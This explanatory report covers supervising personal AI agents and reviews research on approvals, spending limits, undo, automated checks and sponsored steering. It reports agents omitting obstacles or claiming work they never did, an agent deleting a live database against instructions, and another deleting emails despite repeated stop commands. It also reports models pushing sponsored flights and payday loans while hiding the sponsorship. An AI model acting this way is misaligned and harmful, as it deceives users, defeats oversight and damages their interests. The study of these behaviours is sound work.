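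Mitchell and colleagues argue that adapting to agents is different from adapting to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions while a longer plan is under way. The difference is real, although the rise in interruptions among experienced programmers suggests that some people do adapt. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that fuller explanations and logs wouldn't solve the problem, because people rarely read them closely and explanations can create trust the system hasn't earned. They think that expecting better-aligned models to make supervision unnecessary relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

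The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include having people write down their own choice before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, and planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. Anthropic's experiment planted an error for this purpose. A company can also rotate its reviewers or give them breaks. A household has nobody to rotate, so the developer of a personal agent would have to build most of the remedies into the product. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and they do not test the remedies.

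### When an agent leaves out what went wrong

Even an attentive person can judge only what the agent shows them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the company's new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception".

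The models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, so this doesn't mean they were less reliable in general. But human approval does little to catch this kind of omission. An agent might be unable to open the train company's site, buy the ticket from a reseller that charges more for changes, and report "booked, 11.40, direct". Every word would be true, and the user would have no reason to look further. The agent that bought a pink tumbler in Ning and colleagues' test made the same kind of omission when it didn't mention the colour.

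It is encouraging that the instructions helped, because a developer can add them without training a new model. However, they apply to Codex, and developers of other agents would need to write and test their own. Among the failures reported on Reddit, 10.3 per cent involved an agent claiming to have done something it hadn't, so the problem is not confined to OpenAI's tests.

### Spending limits

A spending limit works even when nobody is paying attention. A limit of $20 per order would have stopped the egg purchase, but a user who does a weekly shop through the agent could hardly set it below $50, which would have let the eggs through. The limit caps the size of a mistake but doesn't improve the agent's choices. It also needs to be paired with a monthly limit, because an agent could make four bad purchases of $15 each without reaching the per-order limit.

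How reliable a limit is depends on where it is enforced. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database although the customer had repeatedly told it to make no changes. Wang and colleagues conclude that a prohibition in a prompt is only a request, which the agent weighs against its other instructions. A limit that the bank or card company enforces would hold even if the agent ignored or misread it.

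The case for spending limits rests on this reasoning and on incidents, since neither Wang and colleagues nor Mitchell and colleagues tested them on users. Spending limits also don't prevent the many failures that cost no money at the time, such as the email that Pochampally and colleagues' students regretted, or an agent giving away someone's address.

### Undo

The ability to undo an agent's actions can replace some approvals, but only if somebody designs for it before the agent acts. A director of alignment at Meta watched OpenClaw, the agent that sent the students' emails, begin deleting her Gmail inbox in bulk. She used her phone to tell it repeatedly to stop, but it continued until she reached her computer and shut the process down. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

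An agent that could only move messages to an archive would have caused her only a few minutes' annoyance. In another case, Google's coding agent Antigravity was clearing one project's temporary files when it erased an entire section of the user's drive with a command that skips the recycle bin. An undo button can't restore what an action has already destroyed, so Wang and colleagues treat the ability to undo as depending on which actions the agent is allowed to take.

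Some actions are even harder to reverse because they affect other people. One agent removed another member from a waiting list while exploring how a booking system worked. When someone asked it to undo this, it reported that it couldn't restore the person's place. An agent that cancels a Friday restaurant booking to try for a better table runs the same risk, because another diner may take the first table within minutes.

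These incidents show what can happen when users can't undo an agent's actions, but not how much harm a well-designed undo feature would prevent. Even a well-designed one works only if the user notices the mistake in time, so it suits wrong grocery orders better than overpriced fares, which are harder to notice.

### Proof of completion

To help users notice, Mittal and colleagues suggest that products show evidence of the finished work, such as screenshots or a short video replay. The evidence should come from the system around the agent, because an agent that gives a false report could also misdescribe what it saw. For a dinner reservation, a confirmation sent directly from the restaurant to the diner would be enough.

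Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose that reviewers could compare an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. Software could make the comparison and alert the user only when the two differ. That would catch the agent that claimed a booking it never made, and perhaps the one that bought its ticket from a reseller.

This kind of proof shows whether an action happened, but not whether it was the right one. For example, a restaurant confirmation can be genuine even though the table is upstairs and one of the guests can't climb stairs. Mittal and colleagues did not test their proposal. People may also not look at the proof, just as participants in Zheng and colleagues' study left many sources unopened.

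### Review by exception

The alternative with the most evidence is to have software check every action and involve the person only when something looks wrong. Anthropic's automatic mode is the best-studied example. It immediately allows edits within the project and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. A fast filter examines the rest and errs on the side of blocking. A slower check then uses reasoning to evaluate the actions the filter flags. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead them to a bad decision.

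In the experiment with 1,053 testers, this check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, most of which people had approved. It stopped 800 that testers let through, while testers stopped only six that it let through. It did no worse in long sessions.

The check did slightly less well on mistakes that agents had made in real use. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The second percentage is imprecise because it rests on only about nine misses. In most of these, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up old branches" may not mean branches that colleagues share. Similarly, "sort out dinner" may or may not authorise a £60 deposit.

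Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in automatic mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. These figures, like the approval rates, come from the company and concern coding. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

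Suppose such a check screened errands for the user with 200 approvals a month. If it flagged 20 requests, including three of the four errors, and the user checked all 20 with the same 80 per cent success, they would catch 2.4 errors instead of 0.8, in ten minutes instead of 25. This assumes that people read the flagged requests carefully, which Anthropic's experiment did not test. When Anthropic's check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route on its own, and the person takes over approvals only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Zhang and colleagues' study of group chats is closer to everyday life, but it offers little evidence that people catch more when an agent asks only about risky messages.

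Flagging three errors in four may also be optimistic for personal choices. Any competent observer can see that deleting a database is dangerous, but a booking at the wrong restaurant looks like any other booking. The software could flag a booking that costs twice the usual amount or falls on a night when the calendar is full. It can't flag the upstairs table unless somebody has told it about the guest, so the agent still has to ask who is coming.

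## Whose interests the agent serves

Approvals, spending limits and automated checks are designed to catch mistakes. Suppose an agent picks a restaurant because the restaurant pays the agent's provider a commission. None of these safeguards would flag the booking, because the table is available, the time is right and the bill is within the limit. The user will probably never know that a loyal agent would have chosen somewhere a little better or cheaper.

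A competent agent may still not serve its user's interests if its provider earns money from sellers. Even if the provider is neutral, sellers can shape what the agent reads, and the other side of a bargain may have a stronger agent. The agent's knowledge of the user doesn't prevent any of these problems and can make them worse, because someone who wants to charge the user more could use it to find out what they can afford.

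### When the provider earns from sellers

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when the company running them wants to promote its sponsors. Each model played the assistant on a flight-booking site, with instructions that encouraged but did not require it to favour certain airlines. It had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

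In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight on an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, often without mentioning the sponsorship. The table shows results for five of the models, averaged over the test conditions.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Concealed the sponsorship when bringing up an alternative |
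|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the expensive flight least often of the five, but it almost never told users that an alternative came from a sponsor. An agent that is loyal to users in one way may therefore not be loyal in another. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, so a user who checked the facts would have found no errors.

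On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1 per cent of users who seemed well off and 48.6 per cent of those who seemed poor. Telling a model to consider only the customer's interests lowered the rate in many cases, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 per cent of the time.

The researchers wrote the sponsorship instructions, so the experiment shows what models do when given such instructions, not whether any company gives them. Newer models have also replaced those in the table. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time on average, from 17 per cent for Phi-4-mini to 81 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B. That average is uncertain, because a different AI judge put it at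 71 per cent for the same replies.

The size of the commission had little effect on how often GPT-3.5 Turbo made sponsored recommendations. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 per cent changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points, whereas raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80.

Maier and colleagues also tested a defence that any user could type. They added a request for a neutral table of all the flights, followed by the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0 per cent for the open-weight models and to zero for the two OpenAI models. Most of this drop may not be due to the table, because a request to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, and not to discuss sponsorship, cut the rates to 2.4 and 6.5 per cent respectively. Both requests give the model a rule that leaves little room for favouritism. Choosing the cheapest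 acceptable option would work well for train tickets or washing powder, but poorly for restaurants.

It also wouldn't help someone who doesn't know to ask. When a user described money troubles and the sponsors were payday lenders, the open-weight models promoted payday loans in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200.

An agent could also favour a seller through the questions it asks. If it asks about legroom but not about price, the answers will point towards the airline with the roomier seats. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) explores this possibility using only synthetic shoppers, so how well it would work on people is unknown.

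### Steering people who make the final choice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether users resist such steering as long as they make the final choice, as supporters of bounded delegation might expect. The 2,012 participants, all regular ebook readers, each chose a book from a real catalogue in which the researchers had randomly designated one title in five as "sponsored". The chatbots in the study each ran on one of five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235B, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2.

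| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

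The rate with persuasion was nearly three times the rate with the search engine, and the five models did not differ significantly. The warning and labels reduced the effect of persuasion by only 5.7 points, which could be due to chance.

It is unclear whether anyone ended up with a worse book. The sponsored titles were chosen at random, and people who had faced persuasion were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. A real sponsor, though, may pay for promotion because its product is more expensive or harder to sell. The experiment does show that a person can approve every purchase and still buy largely what the agent's provider wants to sell.

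### What sellers put in front of an agent

A seller that can't pay the provider can still try to influence the agent through the shop's pages. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) had three models shop on an imitation retail site that showed eight versions of a product at a time. The researchers shuffled the positions, varied the prices and ratings, and added labels at random, to measure how each change affected the models' choices.

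A "Sponsored" label made agents slightly less likely to buy a product. If they would otherwise choose it 10 per cent of the time, the label lowered that rate to 8.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0 for GPT-4.1 and 7.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The site's "Overall Pick" badge raised the rate from 10 per cent to 24.3, 19.9 and 42.6 per cent respectively. These agents gave a lot of weight to the shop's endorsement, although a shop may have its own reasons for endorsing a product.

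Position also affected the agents' choices. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first helped it about as much as halving its price. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the effect, which persisted when they read a plain text list instead of a web page. A later poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues reports similar patterns for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025), a simulated market where customers' agents deal with businesses' agents, the customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave faster replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers.

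Sellers can use AI to exploit such habits. When a second model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the agent, without inventing features, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. Having agents reason more may not prevent this. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models from three providers and found that with extra reasoning, the models were still susceptible to nudges, though to different ones.

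Some advertising now goes directly to agents. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for a model to call a tool and read the result. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) examined 101,363 openly accessible services that use the protocol in November and found evidence of advertising on only 579, or 0.57 per cent. The count leaves out services that require a login. Only 9.3 per cent of the ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9 per cent of the links hid where they led. Even when an ad is labelled, the user sees the label only if the agent passes it on.

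### Shops that turn agents away

Some retailers want to block outside agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser could shop through a customer's Amazon account, and accused it of disguising the agent as an ordinary visitor. Perplexity replied that a customer's agent has the customer's permission to be there, and that Amazon wanted people to see its ads. In February 2026 eBay changed its user agreement to bar agents from buying on someone's behalf without its permission.

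Retailers have good reason to want to know who is placing an order, since they have to deal with fraud and returns. They also earn money from placing products where people will see them, and that placement is worth less if an agent does the shopping. The "best price" an agent finds is the best among the shops that allow it. If a shop allows only its own assistant, customers can delegate only to an agent that works for the seller.

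### Bargaining with a stronger agent

In a negotiation, the other side's agent openly works for someone else, and it may be the better negotiator. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate the prices of electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer's agent was given a budget, and the seller's agent was given the wholesale cost.

When both sides used the strong model DeepSeek-R1, buyers got an average of 6.1 per cent off the list price. When the buyer used GPT-3.5 or Qwen2.5-7B instead, the discount was only about 3 per cent and the buyer paid 2.1 per cent more. Sellers lost more from using a weak model, earning 14.1 per cent less with GPT-3.5 than with DeepSeek-R1. The models are all old, and the average payment was about $1.4 million, so these percentages mostly reflect houses and may not apply to cheaper goods such as sofas.

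More recently, Anthropic secretly ran extra versions of its employee market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, or the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Instructions to bargain hard made no significant difference.

The employees with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 was fair, employees rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred Haiku's results, some perhaps because they liked the items better. But people usually see only the deal their own agent made, and without a comparison they can't tell that a better one was possible.

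Strong models lose value in other ways too. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that agents bargaining over supply contracts reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time but took almost three rounds, compared with 1.25 for an ideal negotiator. After losses from delay were included, the agents kept 66.2 per cent of the possible gains, compared with 96.4 per cent for the ideal negotiator.

Fixed rules could remove some of the haggling. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) found in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* that agents generally reached more stable and efficient matches when they submitted rankings to a set procedure than when they negotiated freely. Such a procedure is better suited to assigning school places or appointments than to agreeing on the price of a used bicycle.

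### What an agent has to reveal

To choose well, an agent needs facts that its user wouldn't want to share with a shop, and it has to pass some of them on. A restaurant must know that a party needs a table it can reach without stairs, but not which guest needs it or why. Agents don't reliably make this distinction. In the group-chat experiment by Zhang and colleagues, every agent with full access to its user's private facts revealed at least one of them.

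Disclosing a user's budget can also cost the user money. Zhu and colleagues told buyers' agents not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many did so as soon as the seller asked. Sellers then quoted prices close to the budget, sometimes above the list price, and the buyers' agents accepted. The strongest models avoided paying more than the list price. But agents generally bargained less when they had more to spend, and average discounts were almost 9 points lower with the highest budget than with the lowest. A user may therefore get a better price by giving the agent a budget below their real one.

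Revealing preferences seems to do less harm than revealing a budget. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave agents information about what the other side valued. The agents understood it but did not reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the outcome. This fits the results on budgets, because a seller can quote a budget back to the buyer, while exploiting a preference takes planning. Revealing preferences may become more harmful as agents get better at negotiating.

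People might use an agent to limit what others know about them. Xu and Li (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Integration*, interviewed 12 people about managing their privacy across apps, then showed 116 Americans storyboards of nine possible agents. The three favourites all had half or full autonomy and dealt with information people had already shared, for example by finding and removing old posts. Participants trusted the AI's accuracy more than their own efforts.

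That confidence could easily lead to over-delegation. An agent that cleans up someone's past needs access to every account it cleans, so it brings all their information together in one place. It may also delete a photograph its user would have kept, and someone who trusts it more than themselves is unlikely to check. The agents in the drawings that participants judged made no such mistakes.

### Duties of loyalty, and who pays for the eggs

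A human agent, such as a broker, owes the client a legal duty of loyalty and may not take secret payments from the other side. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so software owes no such duty. Any duty would have to fall on the company that provides the agent.

The Data Care Act, a bill that US senators first introduced in 2018, would create a duty of this kind. It would bar online services from using personal data to benefit themselves at a user's expense, where this would foreseeably cause material harm or be unexpected and highly offensive. That might cover steering someone in debt towards a payday loan. It probably wouldn't cover steering someone towards a dinner that costs £4 more than it should, even if this happened every week.

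Advertising law requires less. The US Federal Trade Commission requires clear and conspicuous disclosure. Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires each ad on an online platform to identify itself as an ad, name its sponsor and explain why the user is seeing it. Pouryousef and colleagues point out that such rules assume a person sees the ad next to its label. *Advertising to Agents* (2026), which measures how sellers' descriptions of their tools affect which tool an agent chooses, leaves open whether US consumer guidance covers text written for agents.

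The law on unwanted purchases was written before these agents existed and doesn't fit them well. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did, so the shop that sold the $31 eggs could expect to be paid. US rules on debit cards protect people against unauthorised transfers, but generally not against transfers by someone they gave the means of payment to. It is unsettled whether an AI agent counts as "someone" under these rules.

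European customers have a simpler remedy in the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, which lets them withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days. They don't have to give a reason, so it doesn't matter whether they or an agent chose the item. But the right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly or hotel rooms booked for particular dates, which are the kinds of things people would ask an agent to buy.

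When a company's own chatbot makes a mistake, the company may have to pay. Wu and colleagues note that Air Canada had to honour a refund policy its chatbot had invented. A mistaken purchase by a personal agent is a harder case because the shop did nothing wrong and the user chose the agent. The user could try to recover the money from the agent's provider, but few people would pursue a claim over a purchase as small as a box of eggs.

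### Do competition and disclosure protect users?

The risk of losing users to a rival will deter providers from offering agents that cheat them only if people can tell which agent is serving them badly. Neither the readers choosing books nor the employees with weaker agents could reliably do so, although the large differences between models in the flight experiment suggest that users could gain by switching. An agent that has spent a year learning someone's needs is also hard to give up. Maier and colleagues expect price-comparison services to limit how much a sponsor can overcharge, as they did for air fares. That is plausible for standard products, whose prices anyone can look up, but less so for choices that depend on personal fit.

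The evidence for disclosure is weaker still. In Salvi and colleagues' study, labels and a warning made little difference to what participants chose. Labels may help more when an agent reads them, because the shopping agents did penalize sponsored products. Pouryousef and colleagues propose attaching a standard note to every ad an agent receives, stating who paid for it and where its link leads. The user's software could then display the note regardless of what the agent mentioned. Nobody has yet tested whether people would read it.

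A third reply is to keep ads apart from answers. OpenAI promised that ads would not influence what ChatGPT recommends, and an audit cited by Pouryousef and colleagues found that ChatGPT displayed them separately, below its response. This supports OpenAI's account of the layout, but it can't establish that ads don't influence the answers. If an agent makes the purchase itself, its user may not even see a page where ads and answers could be kept apart.

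Outside testers could check independence more directly by giving an agent the same errand hundreds of times, changing only which seller pays its provider, and comparing what it buys. They would need the provider's cooperation, or a regulator with the power to demand it, because the sponsorship arrangements are in instructions that users never see.
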